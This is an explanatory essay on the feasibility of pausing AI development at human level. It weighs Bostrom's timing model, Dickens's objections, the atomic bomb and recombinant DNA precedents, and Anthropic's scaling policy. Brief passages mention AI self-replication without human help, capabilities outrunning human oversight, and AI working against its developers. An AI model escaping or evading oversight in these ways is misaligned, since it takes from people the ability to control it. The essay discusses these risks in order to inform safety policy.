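# Can AI development be paused at human level, when it is worth the most?

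## The plan to pause at human-level AI and the objection to it

An AI pause is a temporary stop to training more capable AI models, or to using them inside the companies that build them. Customers can keep using the models already in service. Some supporters want a pause as soon as companies or governments can arrange one. Others would wait until AI reaches roughly human level, meaning that it can do most intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people. They expect each month of this "late pause" to improve safety more than a month of an earlier one would. The main objection is that companies, armed forces and governments may decline to stop, because AI that capable will be worth more to them than any AI before it.

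Discussions of a pause often include two other measures, pacing and withdrawal. Pacing slows the advance of capabilities without halting it. Withdrawal takes a model away from people who already use it, so the company loses income it already has. A company that pauses keeps selling its current models and gives up only the next one.

It also matters who stops. In a unilateral pause, one developer or country stops while its rivals continue, and it can pause for about as long as its lead time over its closest rival before it falls behind. In a coordinated pause, the main rivals stop together, by agreement or under law. The developers here are the few companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

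### Why some people would wait

Grace (2026), in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, lists reasons for waiting to pause, though she rejects them. She reports hearing that today's models are not yet dangerous, and that a pause at the last possible moment would give safety researchers the most advanced AI possible to work with. She also detects an unspoken belief that there is a limited amount of "pausing credit", perhaps a few months, which an early pause would use up. Some people also fear that if development stops and no disaster seems to have been close, the public may lose patience with safety work of every kind.

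The case for pausing at human level depends mostly on the help that advanced AI could give. Today, researchers who want to know how a human-level system behaves can study only its weaker predecessors. Once the system exists, they can study it directly and have it work on making its successors safe.

The same ability limits how long a pause can be delayed, because an AI that can do AI research can help build a better AI, which then speeds up the next round. With this recursive self-improvement, a late pause has to begin after AI becomes useful for safety research but before its capabilities exceed what people can oversee, and nobody knows how much time that leaves.

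In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities: safety progress (developing new capabilities safely), risk evaluation (tracking and forecasting danger) and capability restraint (holding development back when safety requires it). A late pause requires all three within a short time, because somebody has to recognize when to pause, somebody has to stop, and researchers then have to use the time well. Advocates of waiting have mostly argued about how much the researchers could achieve, while their critics doubt that anybody will stop.

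### How long a late pause should last

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case for a late pause in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, given that it might kill them all or might cure aging. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

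The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it, because they would permanently keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. This comparison leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers *x*, which is the subject of most of the paper.

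Bostrom divides the wait before a large-scale rollout of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into two phases. Phase 1 runs from now until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate delay after that. He leaves the term AGI loosely defined, but it corresponds roughly to human-level AI. He expects safety research to progress at a moderate rate in Phase 1, because researchers don't yet have the AGI system to study. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, when they can run the actual system under controlled conditions, probe how it fails, build oversight around it and use its abilities to speed up their work. Because researchers solve the easiest problems first, he expects progress to slow after that and to become very slow after some years.

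One of Bostrom's eight scenarios shows how this determines the length of the pause. In it, AGI arrives in five years, and one person in forty dies each year until a successful launch. Life after the launch is twice as good as life now, benefits lose 3 percent of their value for each year of delay, and people are mildly averse to gambling with their lifespans. The table gives his rates of safety progress and, in the last two columns, the risk that remains when those rates are multiplied out.

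| Period | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk left, starting at 50% | Risk left, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, before AGI | 5 years | 10% | 29.5% | 11.8% |
| Phase 2, first months | 0.3 years | 70% | 20.6% | 8.2% |
| Phase 2, next year | 1 year | 25% | 15.4% | 6.2% |
| Phase 2, next five years | 5 years | 10% | 9.1% | 3.6% |
| Phase 2, afterwards | no limit | 2% | falls slowly | falls slowly |

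In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best pause lasts 1.3 years if the starting risk that AI kills everyone is 50 percent. It lasts 3.6 months if the risk is 20 percent and 4.5 years if it is 95 percent, and at 1 percent there is no pause. We can reconstruct why the pause ends at 1.3 years by comparing what another year of waiting loses and gains. It loses at most about 5.5 percent of the value of a successful launch, because people die in the meantime (2.5 percent) and the benefits come later (3 percent). The ordinary life people enjoy that year offsets part of this loss. While the risk is falling from 20.6 to 15.4 percent, a year of waiting lowers it by five percentage points, which is enough to justify the delay. Another year would lower it by only about one and a half points, which is too little. The pause therefore ends with roughly a 15 percent chance that AI kills everyone,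 a risk that is acceptable under Bostrom's method.

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose the date of AGI. In the same scenario, at 50 percent risk, the best course is then to reach AGI immediately and pause for about four years afterward, because safety research goes much faster once researchers have the system to work with. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan goes further than the usual argument for waiting because it also calls for haste before the pause.

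All of this depends on the windfall. Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect one, but his figures of 70 and 25 percent are assumptions that he has no measurements to check against. People who study the question closely can differ enormously on it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, believes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, even allowing for AI companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary because the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

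Bostrom thinks a pause could be worse than none. One that comes too early may look pointless in hindsight and make people less willing to pause again. Development may move underground or to less scrupulous countries. An exemption for national security could shift the work from civilian companies to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety research. If chips and algorithms keep improving while training is paused, ending the pause could cause a sudden jump in capabilities that is more dangerous than steady progress. A short moratorium could also become a permanent ban, which he considers a disaster in itself.

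Bostrom thinks a front-runner that uses its own lead to take extra precautions avoids many of these dangers, because the pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But he also observes that nobody can tell at present who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. This fits poorly with his scenario, because a few months would cover the first and most productive part of Phase 2, in which the risk falls by about 30 percent, but little of the following year. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects are level, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centers are idle.

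The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his view of AI, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today. Bostrom says so openly and leaves future generations to later work, but Häggström thinks this lets him draw the conclusion without taking responsibility for it, since he can always reply that he merely calculated what one ethical outlook implies. Häggström also thinks most people would refuse to accept even a small chance of everyone's death in exchange for living to a thousand, and that many care about descendants they will never meet. Bostrom does not mention consent, but Häggström would want a solid majority of humanity to agree before anyone took such a step.

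These are strong objections to the speed that Bostrom recommends and to the 15 percent risk he would tolerate. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will want a longer pause than his calculations allow and will see less reason to hurry toward AGI. But the objections don't count against the windfall itself. If researchers learn far more in a month with a human-level system than in a month without one, that is a reason for some of the pause to come late, whatever one believes about future generations.

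### Why stopping may be harder at that point

Bostrom treats the second phase as the one to adjust because he thinks technical difficulty and fierce competition largely determine when AGI arrives, while the pause afterwards may, in at least some scenarios, be more a matter of deliberate choice by company leaders or policymakers. The case for a late pause depends on this point, which his long paper makes only briefly. Why would competition that is too strong to resist before AGI weaken once AGI exists?

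Michael Dickens, in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (13 July 2026), argues that an early pause would be hard but a pause at human level would be harder. He expects AI that can do most jobs as well as skilled people to be enormously profitable, which will create an intense temptation to build something better and lead industry lobbyists to fight any attempt to stop it. A reader of the post added another pressure, the effect of a stock market listing on a company that might want to pause.

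Dickens also argues that an AI clever enough to speed up safety research could speed up capabilities research too, which makes the main reason for waiting also a reason against it. He expects the AI to be better at capabilities research because progress there is easy to measure, and AI tends to do best at tasks with measurable results. Recent models have improved more in mathematics and programming than in writing or philosophy. Such an AI could also make a pause harder to enforce. Work that once needed a team of people with doctorates might need only one person in a garage with the latest model, and inspectors would struggle to find that person.

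The severity of the garage problem depends on how much computing power advanced training needs. If training still takes a vast data center, a clever assistant does not make the data center easier to hide. If better algorithms make training possible on ordinary equipment, a pause could become unenforceable, a possibility Bostrom includes in his own list of dangers. The argument is therefore stronger against a pause of years than against one of months.

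Dickens then considers a developer that has kept its lead to use for safety at the end. At that point, continuing might kill everyone, but stopping would certainly collapse the company's profits, and a rival might kill everyone anyway. He cannot imagine its leaders weighing these risks rationally, because the pressure would bias them toward continuing. Even clear thinking might not help much. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier work on the same timing problem, found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

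Dickens's last argument is that labor that is cheaper and faster than human labor, and that its owner can copy at will, would change society in ways nobody can foresee. He thinks it reckless to let that happen first and then expect a plan made beforehand to work. This is the vaguest of his four arguments, but it applies to a plan for a late pause because such a plan names certain officials, companies and powers, and some of them may no longer hold the same position when the plan comes due.

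Grace also argues that an early pause would be useful practice. Nobody can stop development at the exact moment when stopping becomes important, so it will continue into danger while people are still trying to halt it. An early pause would put in place the means for later ones and show the public that technology can be steered. One reader replied that governments took drastic measures against Covid-19 in 2020, and that the resentment that followed may have left people less willing to accept such measures again. Another thought that the American government could halt work at the large domestic companies very quickly after a bad enough scare, and pointed to recent controls on Anthropic's model Fable. Both replies have some force. Practice helps only if people later judge that the measure was worth it, and governments can act quickly when they have the will, but an emergency order to a few American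 companies would not cover China.

Dickens writes in a footnote that by the time there is enough political support and a workable policy, pausing "as soon as possible" may already mean pausing at human-level AI. If so, advocates of an early pause and advocates of a late one would be asking for a pause at the same time, and both would face the difficulties he describes.

He also gives the best argument against his own position, which is that the public already dislikes AI and will dislike it much more if it takes people's jobs. Unemployment might create enough political will to stop AI development that it outweighs the financial incentive to continue. There is some precedent for this shift in opinion. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) describes how demands for strict regulation, almost unheard of before 2022 even among people worried about AI risk, became common as the systems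 improved, and it infers that further improvement will bring more of them. It is less clear how deep the public's dislike goes. One of Grace's readers noted that AI apps have topped the app store charts for years, which suggests that many people both distrust AI and want to use it.

### Who wants to go on, and why

Dickens writes mostly about money. The case against stopping has military and political sides as well, and they respond to different remedies.

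A coordinated pause weakens the commercial pull on companies and their investors, because a company that stops along with its competitors does not lose customers to their newer models. The military pull acts on states and survives any agreement among companies, since a government that fears a rival's weapons or intelligence services gains nothing from an agreement between two firms in California. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and insists that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland quotes this passage and disagrees with it. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard for a deal of the kind set out in the plan *AI 2040*. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development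 as slowly as possible without losing the race. To reduce the military pull, each side needs a way to check what the other is doing, which takes a long time to build. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the AI race could prove harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

Ministers may want the growth and tax revenue that AI brings, and may fear being blamed for falling behind, but they also answer to voters who have lost work or expect to. An advance in capability can therefore raise both the commercial value of continuing and the political reward for stopping, and it is an open question which rises faster. A company can decide within a week to train its next model, while unemployment has to affect people's lives, and then elections, before it leads to a change in the law.

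### What a pause gives up

A late pause is sometimes said to make companies stop at "peak economic value". Taken literally, this commercial objection overstates what they would give up. A company that stops training new models keeps its customers and its current products, and may find better uses for those products. It loses what the next model would have earned beyond the present one for as long as the pause lasts, along with any customers who leave for a rival that did not stop. If human-level AI is already on sale, the company might be in a very comfortable financial position when it pauses.

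Geoffrey Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) builds a proposal around this difference. A company stops its frontier training runs, and possibly its smaller experiments on capabilities, on terms that suit its own teams. It moves the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training. While the developer in Dickens's account faces collapsing profits, Irving's company improves more slowly for a time and can then return to training. It may still lose ground, and the loss grows with every month that its rivals continue, but it has much more reason to try a pause than Dickens's developer does.

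The cost could nonetheless exceed the earnings of one missing model for two reasons, the first of which is finance. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress has been fast because of a huge, self-reinforcing increase in investment. Investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of scarce funding in which only the gradual improvement of computer chips would drive progress. wolajacy wants superintelligence soon and so has every reason to stress the danger, but the mechanism is plausible because investors pay today for models that do not exist yet. A pause with a known end would alarm them less than an open-ended one, but even a modest loss of confidence would be expensive given the sums involved, which are discussed later with Anthropic's six-week training delay.

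The other reason concerns which model the company holds back. In Bostrom's Phase 2, the human-level system exists and researchers are studying it, but nobody has deployed it at scale. Its owner would have perhaps the most valuable product ever made and earn little from it. The counterpoint about jobs is also weaker at this stage, because a system kept in the laboratory puts few people out of work, so the public anger that might support a pause has not yet arrived. The late pause that looks best for safety research therefore has the weakest support. If the company instead released the human-level system and paused only its successors, it would earn income throughout the pause, which might also be easier to defend politically. But the system would then be in use before anyone had finished studying it.

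### What would count as evidence

Dickens compares early and late pauses, so one failed late pause would not establish his claim. Early pauses can also fail, because the public is unconcerned or nobody sees the danger. His claim gains support if people who had the power to stop, and had intended to, kept going, and if the value of what they were building visibly influenced the decision. A conditional commitment, which is a promise to stop or add safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability, is a good test, and Anthropic made one in 2023. If a company loosens such a promise as its models approach the threshold, and gives competition as the reason, that is close to what Dickens predicts. Pauses that grow shorter as models become more valuable would also support his claim, as would exemptions for the armed forces.

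A stop by someone with a lot to lose from it would be evidence against his argument. The clearest example would be a developer that halted its most capable training run while rivals were close behind, and did not resume it until it had met some safety condition. A government that imposed a stop on its leading companies over their protests would be even stronger evidence, particularly if voters had demanded it.

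Many other actions are weak evidence that a company would accept a long pause. Chief executives lose almost nothing by calling for everyone to slow down. A delayed release may conceal training that continues at full speed, and one of the replies to Grace describes a pause in public deployment alone as "in many ways worse than useless". A halt of a few days after an accident is useful evidence that a company can stop, but it doesn't show whether the company would stop if it stood to lose months.

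The effect of preparation is harder to judge, but it may matter most to anyone deciding what to do now. If stops happened mainly where people had agreed beforehand on what would trigger a stop, who could order it and how it would be carried out, then planning can reduce the problem that the objection describes. If prepared and unprepared actors alike carried on once enough was at stake, advocates of a late pause would have little reason to expect it to happen.

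## Two earlier tests: the atomic bomb in 1945 and recombinant DNA in 1974

In late 1944 the physicists building the atomic bomb lost their main reason for doing so, but nearly all of them carried on. Thirty years later a small group of biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with DNA, and they agreed. The question of stopping work on the bomb arose when it was months from completion and worth more to its owner than ever before, while the biologists stopped before anyone had a product to sell. The two cases allow a rough comparison between a late pause and an early one, though they differ in much besides timing.

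### The bomb after Germany dropped out

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, grew out of fear of a German bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had drafted Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger. Szilard explains in *Reminiscences* that he and his colleagues thought only a bomb of their own could keep Germany from dropping one on them.

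Germany had given up on a bomb early. By late 1942 the Germans thought an attempt would probably fail, and they never built an industrial program on the American scale, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the scientific head of an Allied intelligence mission in Europe, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

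Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, already had doubts by then. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Rotblat vouches for the meaning of the remark but not its exact words. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He refuted it without much trouble, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, supposedly because he was worried about his wife. Holdren's obituary of him, *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

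Other doubters stayed and tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In the spring of 1945 Szilard began asking what the work was now for, and found no sign that anyone senior was discussing it. He wrote a memorandum to Roosevelt that warned of an arms race with the Soviet Union and suggested delaying the bomb's use. Roosevelt died before Szilard could deliver it. President Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who was not persuaded.

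In June a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, sent *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) to the secretary of war. The report opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. The committee did not ask the government to stop building bombs. If international control proved impossible, it wanted the United States to keep the weapon hidden to protect its lead while developing a production method that could supply a substantial stockpile in five or six years.

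Szilard then organized *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). In it, he and 69 co-signers told Truman that Germany's defeat had ended the danger of an atomic attack during the war, and asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. An earlier draft, with 59 signatures, had opposed any use in that phase of the war. Neither version asked for a halt to the work. The final version is dated July 17, one day after the first successful test. It went through army channels, where Groves kept it for a week, and never reached Truman, who was abroad. An official explained the following year that the proper authorities had already settled the matter.

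### Why the work went on

One reason was the money already spent. When Szilard argued against revealing the bomb, even by testing it, Byrnes replied that the government had spent two billion dollars and Congress would want to know what the money had bought. Five years earlier, when the project was still small, a similar fear of wasting money had held it back. In 1940 the chairman of the government's Uranium Committee dissolved a technical group that included recent immigrants, because he worried about a congressional investigation if the government spent half a million dollars on their advice and the chain reaction never worked. Uranium research in the United States then stood still for six months. Franck and colleagues, who had no vote on the matter, thought the public would accept an expensive weapon that stayed in storage, because it had accepted large stocks of unused poison gas.

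Germany's failure removed the scientists' reason for building the bomb, but officials still had a use for it in the war with Japan, which they had been considering as a target by May 1943. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, quotes the minutes of a meeting of the project's Military Policy Committee that month. The general view favored a Japanese fleet as the first target, because the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from the bomb. IEER's *Always the Target* reports that Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was amazed when he discussed this record long after the war.

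On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic energy, recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Four leading physicists on its scientific panel, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, reported two weeks later that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The committee agreed with them on June 21, according to OSTI, an information office of the US Department of Energy. Anyone who believed the bomb would save American soldiers would have expected more of them to die with each month of delay.

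Rivalry with the Soviet Union added to the bomb's value. Byrnes expected Moscow to be easier to deal with in Eastern Europe if American military power impressed it. He also told Szilard, on Groves's authority, that there was no uranium in Russia. If that was true, the United States was so far ahead that it could safely have waited. Franck and colleagues doubted the claim about uranium, but they too thought other countries would need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949. A unilateral pause requires a lead of that length, but Byrnes treated it as an advantage to exploit. A long lead makes stopping less dangerous, but it also gives the leader a reason to finish, because nobody else will have the same technology.

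Momentum also kept the project going. When Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed, they most often said they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives, and others agreed that the project should have ended but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it. Oppenheimer told a government hearing in 1954 that his laboratory had never worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered.

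Szilard and Rotblat both opposed what happened, and Rotblat wrote his account forty years later. But the 1943 minutes were written at the time, and they support the central point that the project's managers never shared the scientists' limited aim. The history fits Dickens's argument that people want a powerful technology more as it gets closer to working. It is weaker evidence that people abandon a plan to stop, because nobody with the authority to stop the project had ever planned to. Rotblat did not expect Groves to end the project once Germany was defeated.

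### The halt in DNA research

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 they could insert it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had considered putting DNA from a virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack warned him about what might happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment off.

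In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. The scientists also called for an international meeting to decide what should happen next. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic technique, were among the signers, so the signers were giving up experiments of their own.

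The scientists who called for the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments had no legal power to enforce it, but no violation became public. Few laboratories could yet do the work, most of the scientists in the field knew one another, and nearly all of them depended on public grants and the good opinion of their peers.

The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the research could resume, with stricter safeguards for experiments judged riskier, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. Some safeguards were physical, such as sealed cabinets and controlled airflow. The more original idea was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much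 of the American research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It began to relax them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not occur.

Little money was at stake in 1974. Stanford did apply for a patent on the Cohen-Boyer technique that November, during the halt, and the resulting patents eventually earned about $250 million. But Genentech, which Boyer co-founded to use the technique, dates from 1976, and in 1974 nobody had investors to reassure or customers to lose. Researchers who waited lost some months, but their rivals were delayed too.

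Restraint became harder once a valuable product was in sight. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for rat insulin, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Genentech built a human insulin gene from chemicals, and the strictest rules did not cover synthetic genes. A competing Harvard group that wanted to use natural human DNA had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. Most of the competitors' work stayed within the rules, but they had come to treat the rules as obstacles. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg advised scientists to agree on limits while public institutions still do most of the research, because it will be too late once company scientists dominate it.

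James Watson, another signer, came to see the alarm as a mistake and fought the restrictions. Some opponents of an early AI pause expect the same kind of regret. Watson's regret did little damage, since the NIH kept its rules in looser form and the field prospered. The episode shows that a small profession can stop for some months while it works out how to continue. It is much weaker evidence that a stop could last many years.

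### Valuable technologies that societies declined

People have held back from some technologies for longer. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists technologies that she believes would be valuable but that people have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and some kinds of vaccine trial. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people think. Even with penicillin, nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug until 1939, although Alexander Fleming had noticed the mold's effect on bacteria in 1928.

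Grace's list is based largely on her own guesses about value. AI Impacts, a research group she co-founded, has looked at a few of the cases more closely. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would have fallen mostly on others.

Nuclear power in the United States is the case where the loss is easiest to calculate. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a set of case studies, Jeffrey Heninger supposes that nuclear plants replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. He estimates that under different regulation nuclear power could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, which would save $16 billion a year. Cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year, and lower emissions would avoid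 some $30 billion in climate damage. Experts dispute the cost estimates behind the $20 figure, and the direct saving would almost disappear if the new plants replaced natural gas instead of coal. Even so, the country seems to have given up a great deal. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, largely because regulators kept tightening the safety rules, and construction of new plants nearly stopped.

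Heninger also studied geoengineering, specifically cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. He puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, which is most of the damage that climate change would otherwise do. But he estimates that a single large country would gain only about $10 billion a year beyond what its existing climate policies achieve. By his account, opponents succeeded by acting early. Until 2006 a taboo limited scientific journals to one or two papers a year on the subject. Researchers attempted two outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, but neither took place. Opposition continues to prevent testing, and governments are reluctant to use an untested method.

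In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the world lost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives by not using these trials early against Covid-19. A study described in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* estimated that they could have brought vaccine approval forward by one to eight months.

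These totals measure what society could have gained, but temptation depends on what the decision-maker could have gained. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, considers this the biggest reason to doubt the cases. Earlier approval might have saved many thousands of lives without earning Pfizer or Moderna much more, since demand for their vaccines was not about to disappear. He cannot tell whether the real temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion. He expects companies to capture the profits from AI more easily than the benefits of nuclear power or geoengineering. A reader of Heninger's essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argued that AI also pays off much sooner than a nuclear plant, since a company can train and release a system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later.

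Nuclear power is nonetheless the best evidence in this group that late restraint is possible. The industry already had factories, customers and powerful companies behind it when regulators made new American plants uneconomic. Germany went further and closed plants that were running well. Shutting down half of them added about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and led to 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, while saving $0.2 billion a year on waste and accident risk. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government chose the phase-out after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan brought large protests. Voters and governments can therefore override an established industry, though in Germany they did so after decades of organized opposition and a frightening accident. Germany also lost no strategic position when France kept its reactors, whereas a country that stopped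 developing AI while a rival continued would worry much more about losing its position.

### How far the comparisons reach

In some ways the bomb should have been easier to stop than human-level AI. One government owned the project and could have ended it with one order. It had no investors to satisfy, and its nearest rival was years behind. Today several companies would have to stop, and each has competitors that could overtake it within months. But the United States was fighting a world war in 1945, and its leaders believed the bomb would end it. No AI company in peacetime can say that thousands of its country's soldiers will die if it stops for three months. The bomb is therefore a poor guide to how a company would behave under commercial pressure, but a better one to how a government might behave if it came to see advanced AI as a decisive weapon.

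The gap between the people who build a technology and the people who control it does carry over from 1945. Researchers may join an AI company to make the technology safe, and may assume that its leaders will stop when safety requires it. But the company's directors, its investors and the government may each have other reasons to continue, and those reasons remain even if the original reason for the work disappears. In 1974 this gap hardly existed, because the scientists who called for the halt ran their own laboratories.

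The DNA halt involved few participants, and similarly only a few companies train the most capable AI models. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that only one or a few firms can do the most advanced work at several stages of the hardware supply chain, which would make regulation easier. But AI companies don't share a source of public grants that could make them comply, and they have far more to lose by waiting than a university biologist did. They also can't rely on the kind of taboo that held back geoengineering, a field that barely existed at the time. As Korzekwa points out, AI already has a huge body of research and many people who have built careers on it. He also notes that regulation that works fairly well might protect less against AI than against nuclear power. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a rule that prevents most of them prevents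 most of the danger, but a single AI system might be enough to cause a worldwide disaster.

The DNA halt is closer to a late AI pause in how the time could be used. Biologists used it to work out containment, which made the later research safer. A pause in building the bomb would have left time for diplomacy, but laboratory work could not have made the weapon harmless. Advocates of a late pause expect safety research to do for AI what containment did for DNA research. However, Berg and his colleagues had a much simpler problem, since they could weaken the bacteria and did not have to worry that the bacteria would work against them.

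The two cases also differ in preparation. The biologists named the experiments that would stop and called for a meeting to decide when they could start again. The Manhattan Project had no agreed condition for ending, and its secrecy made it hard for the scientists to discuss one. We can't tell from this whether a condition written down in 1943 would have been followed in 1945, when Byrnes had to account for two billion dollars in spending and consider the Soviet army in Eastern Europe.

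## Anthropic's written promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic set out its condition for stopping in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks from its own models. It still had little to lose by stopping. The company was then worth about $4 billion, according to the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, and its models did little besides chat. One reply to Dickens is that a developer should make the decision to stop before it is tempted to continue, and Anthropic tried to do so.

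### How the promise worked

A conditional commitment has four parts: a threshold, a test, a required safeguard and a consequence. In Anthropic's rule on biological weapons, the threshold was enough skill in biology to help someone make such a weapon. Anthropic tested its models for that skill. If a model had it, the company had to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

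Anthropic accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to follow the safety procedures, according to wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the promise as covering both development and deployment. A promise only to delay releases would have been much weaker, because the company could have kept training.

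Anthropic sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It described the third level, ASL-3, in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. In a later post about the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company. It had hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would help, so the hardest part of the promise depended from the start on governments acting.

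### The argument about promising to stop later

In 2023, supporters of conditional pauses argued that they were better than an immediate halt. Beyond the usual reasons for waiting, one supporter argued that people would agree to a longer pause once they had clear evidence of danger, and that a conditional pause would attract wider support. Hardly anyone defends building an AI system known to be very dangerous, and nobody would have to stop anything they already do. This supporter wanted regulation that bound every developer. For example, a regulator might order a pause once a model could complete 80 percent of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help, with 80 percent reliability on each step.

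Another supporter had spent months helping companies adopt policies like Anthropic's, and disclosed being married to Anthropic's president. This supporter would have preferred an immediate worldwide pause on chip and algorithm development as well as training, but saw no coalition for it. People who thought the danger remote, or who worried mainly about the United States falling behind, might still agree that certain test results would justify stopping. To this supporter, the most valuable step seemed to be convincing them that a pause needed preparation, since the exact conditions could change later. The supporter also warned that voluntary policies were not enough, and that the law should eventually be stricter than any company's own rules.

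A writer on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk, thought the wide support was a bad sign, arguing that companies accept conditional promises because these require nothing of them today, and that they probably expect to keep arguing that the time to stop has not come. If a test did show danger, the writer expected people inside the company to look for the smallest argument that would let them resume work, and many to claim that a more reckless rival would otherwise get ahead. The writer gave no probability for this, but feared that the whole approach was false reassurance. Neither side could point to a case in 2023, because no company had yet reached a threshold that mattered.

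### The promise while it was cheap to keep

The policy changed Anthropic's behavior during its first two years. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. It had built increasingly accurate filters against chemical and biological misuse to meet the ASL-3 standard, and it reports that it managed this alone and at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the policy's first version.

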